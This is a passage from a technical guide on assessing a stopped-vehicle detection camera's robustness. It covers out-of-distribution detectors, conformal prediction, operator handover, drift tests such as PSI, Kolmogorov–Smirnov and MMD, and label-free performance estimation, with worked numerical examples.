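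The rules must also allow for measurement error. Suppose the visibility sensor can be wrong by up to 10% in either direction. When true visibility is 200 metres, the sensor may show 220, so the software must raise the alarm at any reading below 220 metres. It will therefore sometimes raise the alarm when true visibility is as high as 244 metres. The provider should also require a higher reading, say 250 metres for ten minutes, before the camera resumes work. Otherwise the camera might switch on and off repeatedly as the fog drifts past.

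Direct checks miss unlisted conditions, such as a spider's web on the lens, and their results depend on where the sensor is. The visibility sensor measures fog at the mast, so it can miss a fog bank that hides the road 150 metres away.

### Learned detectors

A learned detector scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Unlike a direct check, it may respond to something nobody anticipated, such as a spider's web. Researchers call this approach out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

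The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each of its *K* possible answers and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Its confidence is the largest probability:

confidence = max over *k* of e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*_K))

The energy score uses the same raw scores but doesn't convert them into probabilities. In the version where a higher value means a more familiar input, it is:

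energy score = log(e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*_K))

Thick fog can lower the energy score without changing the softmax confidence. Suppose that on an ordinary empty road, the camera's raw scores are 8 for "no stopped vehicle" and 2 for "stopped vehicle", and that in thick fog both fall by 7, to 1 and −5. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the camera's confidence that the road is clear stays at 99.8%. The energy score falls from about 8 to about 1, so a threshold of 5 would flag the fog.

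De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, analysed softmax confidence and energy scores in models that match images with words. Softmax confidence reflects how clearly one answer stands out but not how strongly the image matches any answer, while energy mostly does the reverse.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Features are the numbers a network computes from an input just before it chooses an answer. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features *f* with the average features *μ* of a class in the training data:

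D² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If there is only one feature, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean, so D² is 9. The detector calculates D² for every class and uses the smallest value.

Reconstruction error comes from a second network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. If *x* is the original image and *x̂* the rebuilt one, the error is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The network should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, but it does not always do so, because a featureless grey image of fog may be easier to rebuild than a busy road.

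A detector can also be very simple. Dario and colleagues' detector for unfamiliar images measures only brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. It flags any image with a value in the tails of the training data, for example the outer 1%. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking inside the model for the features that its answers are known to depend on, and discarding the answer if they are absent.

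### Abstaining when unsure

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes everything else to a person. Suppose the camera would be wrong on 4.8% of clips if it answered all of them. If it passes the least certain 10% to an operator and would have been wrong on 30% of those, its error rate on the other 90% falls to 2%. This works only while confidence and errors are related as they were in the test data. In thick fog the camera is 99.8% confident, so it would not pass those clips to the operator.

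Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee. The camera's provider could use it as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled clips that played no part in training.
2. For each clip, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and use the 950th as the limit.
4. For each new clip, calculate the same value for both possible answers and keep every answer within the limit. If exactly one answer remains, use it, and otherwise pass the clip to an operator.

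On average, the answers kept will include the right one at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new clip and the 999 old ones is equally likely. The new clip is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950.

Distribution shift breaks this assumption, even inside the stated domain. Suppose the method misses the right answer in 3.5% of clear clips, 8% of rainy ones and 20% of foggy ones. With 80% clear weather, 15% rain and 5% fog, the overall rate is 5%, as intended. At a site with 60% clear weather, 20% rain and 20% fog, the rate is 7.7%. The provider can calibrate separately for each kind of weather, but only for the kinds it has clips of.

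The 95% guarantee also doesn't apply to the clips the camera decides alone. If it passes 2,000 of 10,000 clips to an operator because it can't rule out either answer, all 500 or so failures are among the other 8,000, a rate of about 6%. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate on those clips as well as the guarantee.

### Testing a detector

A detector test needs inputs from both inside and outside the domain. Researchers divide those from outside into near and far. For the camera, rain of 12 mm/h, visibility of 150 metres and light snow are near, while a view inside a workshop is far. Near inputs are harder to detect, and they matter more because weather usually passes a limit gradually. The provider should also include difficult inputs from inside the domain, such as permitted fog, to see whether the detector rejects them needlessly.

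Researchers often summarise the results as AUROC, the AUC for distinguishing inputs outside the domain from those inside it, where random guessing scores 50%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a detector in service uses only one. For one of the benchmark's nine anomalies, the detector with the lower false-alarm rate also had the lower AUROC. A provider should therefore fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and report the detection rate at the corresponding threshold, separately for near and far out-of-domain inputs.

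FPR95, a common measure of detector error, is defined in two opposite ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measures the share of out-of-distribution inputs it also accepts. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats out-of-distribution inputs as the positive class, so it sets the threshold to catch 95% of them and measures the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. An FPR95 of 60% could therefore mean that a detector accepts 60% of out-of-distribution inputs or that it rejects 60% of in-distribution inputs.

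As with alarms for stopped vehicles, most alarms may be false if outsiders are rare. Suppose 1% of the camera's images are outside the domain, and the detector catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 images:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. If the detector checks one image a minute, the operator gets about 70 false alarms a day. In a foggy month when 20% of images are outside the domain, the same detector produces 1,900 correct alarms and 400 false ones per 10,000 images, so 83% are correct. A provider that tests on equal numbers of images from inside and outside the domain will find that 95% of alarms are correct, a higher share than the operator gets in either case.

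The provider also has to measure how a monitor affects the errors of the whole system. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 images of 79 runways. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first four columns below come from their results, as shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
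|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Written limits on the aircraft's position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Signs of error inside the model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 8.2 points of errors instead of 9.7, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. An assessor who receives only the "errors left" column should also ask for the last two columns.

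### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on several image collections. For ImageNet, the near outsiders are photographs of other objects that resemble its 1,000 categories, and the far ones include textures and a separate collection of plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, the far outsiders include handwritten digits. The table gives AUROC for five methods:

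| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| ASH (adjusts the network's internal signals) | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

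Of the five detectors, ASH performs best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10, so its rank on one dataset would mislead someone choosing a detector for the other. On ImageNet, near out-of-distribution inputs are also much harder to detect than far ones, and the Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing on the near ones.

These figures are for clean photographs. When Zhang and colleagues also counted blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same 1,000 categories as in-distribution, the AUROC of most methods on near-out-of-distribution inputs fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors tended to reject inputs that merely looked different, so they might also reject images taken in rain or fog, where the camera is supposed to work.

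Results on newer benchmarks are similar. With ImageNet as the familiar data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 18.2% for its own detector on textures, but 60.9% on a set of out-of-domain inputs that are closer to the familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the error on handwritten digits rounds to zero. A provider could therefore obtain almost any result by choosing easier or harder out-of-domain inputs.

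De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 data sets, and every detector missed at least 89% of out-of-domain inputs on at least one of them. On photographs of birds, a confidence score missed 23% of these inputs and a score based on the strongest raw match missed only 2%, but on ImageNet the confidence score did better. Replacing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons. Combining several scores cut one detector's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. The researchers advise providers to revalidate a detector whenever the data or the model changes.

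In some older tests, some of the images labelled as outsiders belonged to the familiar categories. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, avoided this by photographing 3.1 million separate objects, such as grains, nuts and pieces of glass, in an industrial sorting machine and cleaning the machine after each of the 444 classes. They tested 22 methods and concluded that reliable detection is still unsolved, even for outsiders that look nothing like the familiar objects.

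### Can learned detection be trusted at all?

Mathematical results rule out a detector that works for everything. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved several theorems on situations in which no algorithm can learn the task. A detector learns from familiar data but must recognise data that was not in its training set. If the two kinds overlap, some inputs could belong to either. For example, if a camera's domain ends at 10 mm/h of rain, a picture taken at 9.9 mm/h may look exactly like one taken at 10.1 mm/h. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that learning can be impossible even without any overlap.

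Fang also observes that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection can be learned. *A Closer Look* finds that several negative results become positive if one accepts a weaker guarantee. In the rain example, a rain gauge is a simple practical solution. The theorems are a good reason to reject a claim that a detector recognises "any unfamiliar input", but a provider may still be able to show that its detector recognises snow.

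In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should aim to detect the model's errors, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. To test how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of data and model, using labels that identify the OOD images. Even when those images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered images of familiar objects.

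A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar inputs can still reject correct answers. In one example, doubling the brightness of images lowered a model's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all of these images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

This argument is convincing for testing, where the right answers are known. Guérin and colleagues also found a simple way to improve monitors, which is to fit them only on the training examples that the model gets right. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

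In service, a monitor that looks for signs of error inside the model can fail together with the model. This monitor was the most efficient on the ordinary runway images, but when Dario and colleagues added the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The simple monitor of brightness and edges rejected every one of these images. A provider that wants protection from both ordinary errors and sudden changes therefore has reason to use more than one kind of monitor, and to account for the extra alarms.

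Li and colleagues argue that common detectors measure the wrong thing. Confidence-based methods measure whether the model is unsure which of its known answers applies, and distance-based methods measure whether the model's features for the input are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Training a model only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

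In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from these familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Across 14 larger models, confidence-type scores accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The models were also uncertain about familiar photographs that showed several objects.

Several possible remedies helped only partly:

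- Larger models: the largest one tested still confused some near outsiders with familiar images so thoroughly that at least 5% error remained, whatever score the detector used.
- Training on examples of outsiders: this improved most detection results for new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.
- A separate "anything else" answer: it worked when later outsiders resembled those in training. A model that had seen cups as outsiders recognised bottles but not hamsters.
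- Models of how probable an input is: a better description of familiar data did not reliably lead to better detection.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about large models. In their tests, a classifier built on DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, was consistently better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than one trained in the usual way. The two results are compatible, since a method can improve steadily and still be too unreliable to support a safety claim.

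Li and colleagues also ask developers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or report it. This is good advice for the camera, which should keep working when a new lens makes the picture slightly softer, since an alarm would only be a nuisance. In snow, it should raise an alarm even if it happens to detect the next car. A direct check can distinguish these cases because somebody has written down which changes are acceptable. A learned score cannot do this alone, so it is best used as a second layer for conditions that nobody can measure, with any claim about it limited to the kinds of out-of-domain inputs included in the test.

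### Evidence for detection and handover

When robustness depends on handing control to a person, the assessment can focus on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 describes this at the end of clause 6 as the ability to flag inputs "completely out of" the system's data distribution. Taken literally, that description covers only the easy cases. A provider could show that its detector recognises a covered lens and never test it at a visibility of 180 metres, which is just outside the camera's limit and much more common.

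The clause also covers only detection, not how quickly the operator must respond. An assessor needs evidence for every step from measuring the conditions to responding. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists these steps as correct measurement of the conditions, detection and a safe manoeuvre; a system with a human operator has more steps.

| What must be true | Evidence for the camera |
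|---|---|
| The measurements are correct | Comparison with a reference instrument, especially close to the limits |
| The software recognises the exit | Tests just inside and just outside each limit, with combinations and missing readings |
| The alarm reaches the control room | Tests with a slow or broken network connection |
| An operator responds in time | Unannounced drills by day and by night |
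| The replacement is good enough | The miss rate of whatever the operator uses instead |

The provider can work out the available time from how fast conditions change. Suppose the stated domain requires at least 200 metres of visibility on a mountain road, where visibility can fall by 25 metres a minute. The software needs 30 seconds of readings before it raises an alarm, and the operator then needs 90 seconds to take over. Visibility can fall by 50 metres in those two minutes, so the process must start while visibility is still 250 metres. Allowing for a sensor error of 10% raises the threshold to 275 metres, compared with 220 metres if the provider ignored the two-minute delay.

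Waiting for more readings would reduce false alarms but use up part of this time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore evaluates a detector by both its delay and its average time between false alarms. If the camera's detector checks one image a minute with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will raise a false alarm every 20 minutes on average. Requiring three suspicious images in a row would make false alarms less frequent but add two minutes to the delay, which is as long as the whole handover takes.

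The provider and the road authority should agree on a maximum response time for the worst realistic case and test whether operators meet it, because an average from a quiet day isn't sufficient evidence. Fog may affect 40 cameras at once, and an operator who needs 90 seconds for each would take an hour to check them all. If 59 drills produce no late response, the true rate of late responses is below 5% at 95% confidence, provided the drills resemble real events.

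The system also needs a plan for when nobody responds. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists a vehicle's manoeuvre to a safe state as an alternative to a planned takeover by a remote operator. The camera's automatic fallback could be a lower speed limit that stays in force until an operator confirms that somebody is watching the road.

Finally, the operator must be able to detect stopped cars more reliably than the camera. A person looking at the same foggy picture may not see the car either, so the control room may need radar, a patrol or reports from drivers. Suppose the software recognises 95% of exits from the domain, 99% of alarms arrive and operators respond in time to 90% of them. If these steps fail independently, the handover works about 85% of the time. If the operator misses 15% of stopped vehicles after a handover and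 the unattended camera misses half, the whole system misses about 20%. The provider should report this figure, because the detector's 95% covers only the first step.

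## Monitoring for drift in service

Drift can make a system much less reliable without taking any input outside the stated domain. The camera's provider expected 80% of stopped vehicles to be in clear weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog. Suppose the road authority gradually adds cameras along a river valley, and the mix becomes 60% clear, 15% rain and 25% fog. Visibility never falls below the 200-metre limit, and the model does not change.

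| Weather | Miss rate | Missed per 10,000 stopped vehicles, old mix | Missed per 10,000, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3% | 240 | 180 |
| Rain | 8% | 120 | 120 |
| Fog | 20% | 100 | 500 |
| All | | 460 (4.6%) | 800 (8.0%) |

The new overall miss rate is 0.60 × 3% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.0%, which is above the road authority's limit of 5% of stopped vehicles. Each percentage point of stops that moves from clear weather to fog adds 0.17 points to the miss rate, so the camera exceeds the limit once fog accounts for about 7.4% of stops. To notice this shift, somebody has to compare whole groups of inputs over time.

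### A monitoring plan

Before the system goes into service, a provider should settle the reference sample, the signals to watch, the time window, the alarm limit and who acts on an alarm.

The reference sample should be the provider's validation data or the expected frequencies in the statement of conditions of use. Comparing each month with the previous one is easier, but it misses slow drift. If the share of fog starts at 5% and rises by 2 percentage points a month, it reaches 25% in ten months, although no month looks very different from the one before. The provider should also allow for the seasons, because comparing November with an annual average will raise an alarm every year.

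Each signal has its own weakness, so a plan needs several.

| Signal | Example for the camera | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Weather at each stop, image brightness | The change may be harmless |
| Outputs | Number of alarms per day | A fall may mean fewer breakdowns or more misses |
| Confidence | Average detection score | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Operator overrides | Lanes that operators reopen at once | Overrides reveal false alarms but not misses |
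| Delayed true outcomes | Stops that patrols or breakdown services confirm later | The information is late and incomplete |

The camera's alarms are a biased measure of the mix of conditions in which vehicles stop. Because the camera misses more vehicles in fog, only about 22% of its detections would come from fog when the true share is 25%. The provider should therefore take the mix from the road authority's incident log, provided the log also includes stops that patrols and drivers reported.

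The right window depends on how many records arrive. If the log lists 400 stops a month, a week has about 100. Five of those should be in fog, but by chance there could easily be two or nine. A month gives a steadier figure but delays the alarm.

To detect slow drift, the provider can keep a running total, a method from statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Of 400 stops a month, 20 should be in fog. Each month, the provider adds any foggy stops above 25 to the total, subtracts any shortfall below 25 without letting the total go below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If foggy stops rise to 30 a month and stay there, which might not look unusual in any one month, the alarm comes after four months. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested statistical process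 control on medical images, in simulations with 100 images a day for 60 days, and detected changes including a switch from adult to child patients.

The provider should base the alarm limit on the harm. Each month, it can multiply the current share of stops in each condition by the known miss rate for that condition, add the results, and raise an alarm if the forecast overall miss rate exceeds 5%. With 400 stops and the usual amount of rain, the alarm is raised when 30 or more stops are in fog. If nothing had changed and the stops were independent of each other, the chance of that many fog stops in any one month would be about 2%.

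Finally, the plan should name the people responsible and their deadlines. For the camera, the control room might add patrols in fog within a day, and the provider might check a labelled sample within a week. The provider's legal duties to the authorities and its customers after an alarm are a separate matter.

### The population stability index

Many organisations set their alarm on a single number, the population stability index (PSI). It comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit-scoring model. Banks need an early indicator because they may wait 12 months to learn who has failed to repay. To calculate it, divide the data into groups and compare each group's current share *p* with its reference share *q*:

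PSI = sum over all groups of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

For the camera's weather mix:

- Clear: (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = 0.058
- Rain: (0.15 − 0.15) × ln(0.15 / 0.15) = 0
- Fog: (0.25 − 0.05) × ln(0.25 / 0.05) = 0.322

The total is 0.38. By the customary rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to just under 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change, so the camera's provider should act.

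The basis for these limits is weak. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to Lewis, an earlier writer on credit scoring. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits as arbitrary constants and the index's origins as poorly documented. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) says that practitioners use the limits without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

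One problem is that the fixed limits do not account for sample size. With 50 records in ten equal groups, the PSI will exceed 0.25 about one time in five even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 stops in three groups, a value of 0.001 would be hard to explain by chance. According to Potgieter and colleagues, the fixed limits signal the need for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. The researchers propose a statistic whose alarm limit depends on the sample size, the number of groups and how much change the user can tolerate.

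A better statistical limit would still not measure harm. When fog reaches 7.4% of stops and the camera exceeds the road authority's limit, the PSI is only 0.01. By the time the PSI reaches 0.25, fog accounts for about 20% of stops and the miss rate is above 7%. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group disappears completely, so a July without fog would produce the strongest possible alarm even though the miss rate had fallen to 3.8%.

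du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap between two distributions. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group, which for the camera gives 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. In other words, a fifth of all stops have moved to a different kind of weather. This is clearer than "0.38", but the provider still needs the miss rates to know whether the move matters.

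### Three tests for drift

The PSI requires data to be sorted into groups, but images and texts have no obvious groups. Statistical tests can compare such data more directly. Each test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Testers commonly raise an alarm if the p-value is below 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time, such as visibility. For every possible value, it calculates the share of records at or below that value in the old data and in the new, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If visibility was below 1,000 metres in 5% of the old records and 25% of the new ones, the gap is at least 0.20. With 100 records in each sample, a gap of about 0.19 triggers an alarm at the 5% significance level. With 50 in each, the gap must be about 0.27, so the test could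 miss the same change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once, for example all the features that a network computes from an image. It needs a similarity score for any two records, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Then:

MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new

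If these averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30. To check whether 0.30 is unusual, the tester mixes the old and new records, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the value, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If ten of the random divisions give 0.30 or more, the p-value is (10 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1.1%.

In the third test, the tester trains a classifier on half of the data to tell old records from new ones, then tries it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. If it gets 120 of 200 clips it was not trained on right, the chance of doing that well by guessing is about 0.3%. The classifier also picks out the clips that look most typical of the new data, and staff who look at these clips may see at once that fog, a new lens or a dirty window caused the change.

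In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated many kinds of shift, including noise, rotated images and the removal of one class, and counted how many each test detected at the 5% level.

| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
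| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The best method overall was one of the simplest, because it uses the model's output probabilities, which a provider already has. But these averages combine very different results. With 100 images, the best method found 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones, and even with 10,000 it found only about half of the small ones. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the detection rate with 100 images was 25%. In the camera's case, about a fifth of the stops have changed from clear weather to fog, so a provider should expect to need at least hundreds of images.

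### Drift that matters and drift that does not

When a test detects drift, it shows that the data have changed, not that the system has got worse. With enough records, a test can detect almost any change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it would reject stability, although few bankers would consider the change important. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the training and test images of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets, but this did not harm the classifier's performance.

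A model's performance can also stay the same when conditions change sharply. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) covers 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. It follows a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia, into the first wave of COVID-19. The model's average AUC barely changed, but a test that applied MMD to the images and the model's outputs together detected both the start and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

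The researchers correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. Even for a hospital that cares about performance rather than drift, a stable AUC is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't cover everything that matters. The model had no category for COVID-19, so its AUC could not show how it handled the new disease as such. AUC also measures how well a model ranks cases, so it can stay the same when a disease becomes much more common and the number of missed patients rises with it. Averaging can hide changes too. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

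The drift tests were also less sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others. In further simulations, the researchers replaced part of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. For men, it took 40%, and with only 500 images the test never came close to triggering an alarm. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A monitor can therefore take much longer to detect a change that affects one group than the same change in another, and the provider should check for this difference among the groups that its system affects.

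Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated detection from harm more directly. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in a way that mathematically could not change any of the outputs used in the study. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blur and lower contrast. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

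The best monitor depended on the kind of harm. Changes in the average output best predicted errors in the predicted probabilities, where the internal monitors did no better than a simple average of past harm. But an internal monitor best predicted losses in AUC and in performance at a fixed alarm threshold. The experiment used simulated changes, and both models fell short of the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand. It is good evidence that an alarm and a loss of performance are different things, but weaker evidence about which monitor to use. The camera's provider could reasonably watch both the outputs and the internal monitors, and treat an alarm from either as a reason to label some new footage.

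### Repeated testing

Repeated testing can cause false alarms, as harmless drift does. A provider that tests 20 signals a month at the 5% level should expect about 12 false alarms a year. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 signals needs a p-value below 0.25% to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in one month to no more than 5%, but it makes small changes harder to detect, and false alarms still accumulate as the tests are repeated each month.

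Sequential tests solve the problem of time, because they allow somebody to look at the data after every new record. One version works like a bet against the old mix. The provider starts with 1 point and updates it after each stopped vehicle:

- In fog, multiply by 0.25 / 0.05 = 5.
- In clear weather, multiply by 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
- In rain, change nothing.

As long as the old mix holds, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 5 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 1 = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. Under the new mix, the score typically reaches 100 after a little over 20 stops.

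This result is so good because the provider guessed the new mix exactly and the calculation treats every stop as independent, whereas real weather comes in spells. If three vehicles stop in the same bank of fog, the score rises by a factor of 125 and triggers the alarm, although there was only one foggy morning. The provider could count each spell of fog once, but the alarm would then be slower. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between neighbouring records as an open problem. Badea and colleagues describe later sequential methods, including one that tracks observed errors and another that tracks estimated ones with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

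### Estimating performance without labels

Drift alone is weak evidence of harm, so a provider also wants to know the model's error rate. Because the correct answers needed to measure it usually arrive late or cost money, researchers have developed ways to estimate performance from the model's confidence.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's error rate in service, using a confidence threshold set on labelled data from before release. Suppose the model is wrong on 46 of 1,000 labelled clips. The provider sets the threshold so that 46 of the 1,000 clips fall below it, say at 0.70. If 80 of 1,000 new clips in service then fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 8%.

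For the camera, the overall error rate is the wrong thing to estimate, because it barely changes when the camera misses more stopped vehicles. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a stopped vehicle, so that a million clips include about 1,000 with a vehicle. At a miss rate of 4.6% and with one false alarm per 1,000 empty clips, the camera makes 46 misses and 999 false alarms, or 1,045 errors. If the miss rate rises to 8.0%, the total rises only to 1,079, because most of the errors are false alarms.

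Confidence-based performance estimation can estimate false alarms and missed vehicles separately by treating the model's output as a true probability. Suppose that, in 10,000 clips from a busy stretch of road, the camera raises 50 alarms with an average probability of 0.92, which implies 46 real vehicles. The other 9,950 clips have an average probability of 0.0004, which implies about four missed vehicles. The estimated miss rate is 4 / (46 + 4) = 8%.

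In this example, if the true average in the clips without alarms is 0.0008 instead of 0.0004, there are eight missed vehicles and the miss rate is about 15%. The method therefore works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that vehicles are present in 1% of the clips to which the model gives a probability of 1%. This must hold in fog as well as on average. If it does, the method still works after the change from 80/15/5 to 60/15/25, because the relation between image and correct answer has stayed the same.

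Neither method detects concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. When the hard shoulder becomes a live lane, images of cars parked there look the same as before. The model therefore predicts with the same confidence that no alarm is needed, even though one is now needed, and the estimated error rate does not change. Tests for changes in the model's inputs or outputs will also miss this shift.

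AESIA recommends confidence-based estimation for classifiers when the true answers are unavailable, and a related method for systems that predict quantities. It also repeats a claim that NannyML is the only open-source tool that can fully capture the effect of data drift on accuracy. The word "fully" is too strong. Badea and colleagues note that such estimates fail when a shift changes the errors but not the signal used to estimate them, or changes the signal but not the errors.

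### A small labelled sample

Labelling a modest number of stops can reveal a problem that none of these methods can detect. Suppose that 40 of next month's 200 sampled stops are on the former hard shoulder, and the camera reports none of them. It also misses about seven of the other 160. Staff who label the stops by the new rule will count about 47 misses in 200, or almost 24%, which is high enough to show that something is wrong without a statistical test.

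Detecting smaller changes takes more labels. At the old miss rate of 4.6%, a sample of 200 stops contains about nine misses. If the provider raises an alarm at 15 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of months while the miss rate is unchanged. If the rate rises to 8.0%, the provider will detect the rise in about 64% of months. With 400 stops and an alarm at 26 or more misses, the false-alarm rate is similar and the monthly chance of detecting the rise is almost 90%.

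The sample must include vehicles that the camera missed. Labelling random footage is an inefficient way to find them, since 10,000 clips contain only about ten stopped vehicles. Staff can find them with less work by checking whether the camera raised an alarm at each time and place recorded in the incident log. The log omits vehicles that nobody reported, so staff should also watch some random footage, especially footage recorded at night or in fog.

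A fixed sampling scheme can hide the drift it should reveal. Kore and colleagues warn about this with an example of male and female patients. If the camera's provider has its staff label 160 clear stops, 30 rainy ones and 10 foggy ones every month to match the original mix, they will keep finding a miss rate of about 4.6%, however foggy the roads become. The provider should instead label enough stops in each kind of weather, including far more than ten in fog, and weight the results by the current mix.

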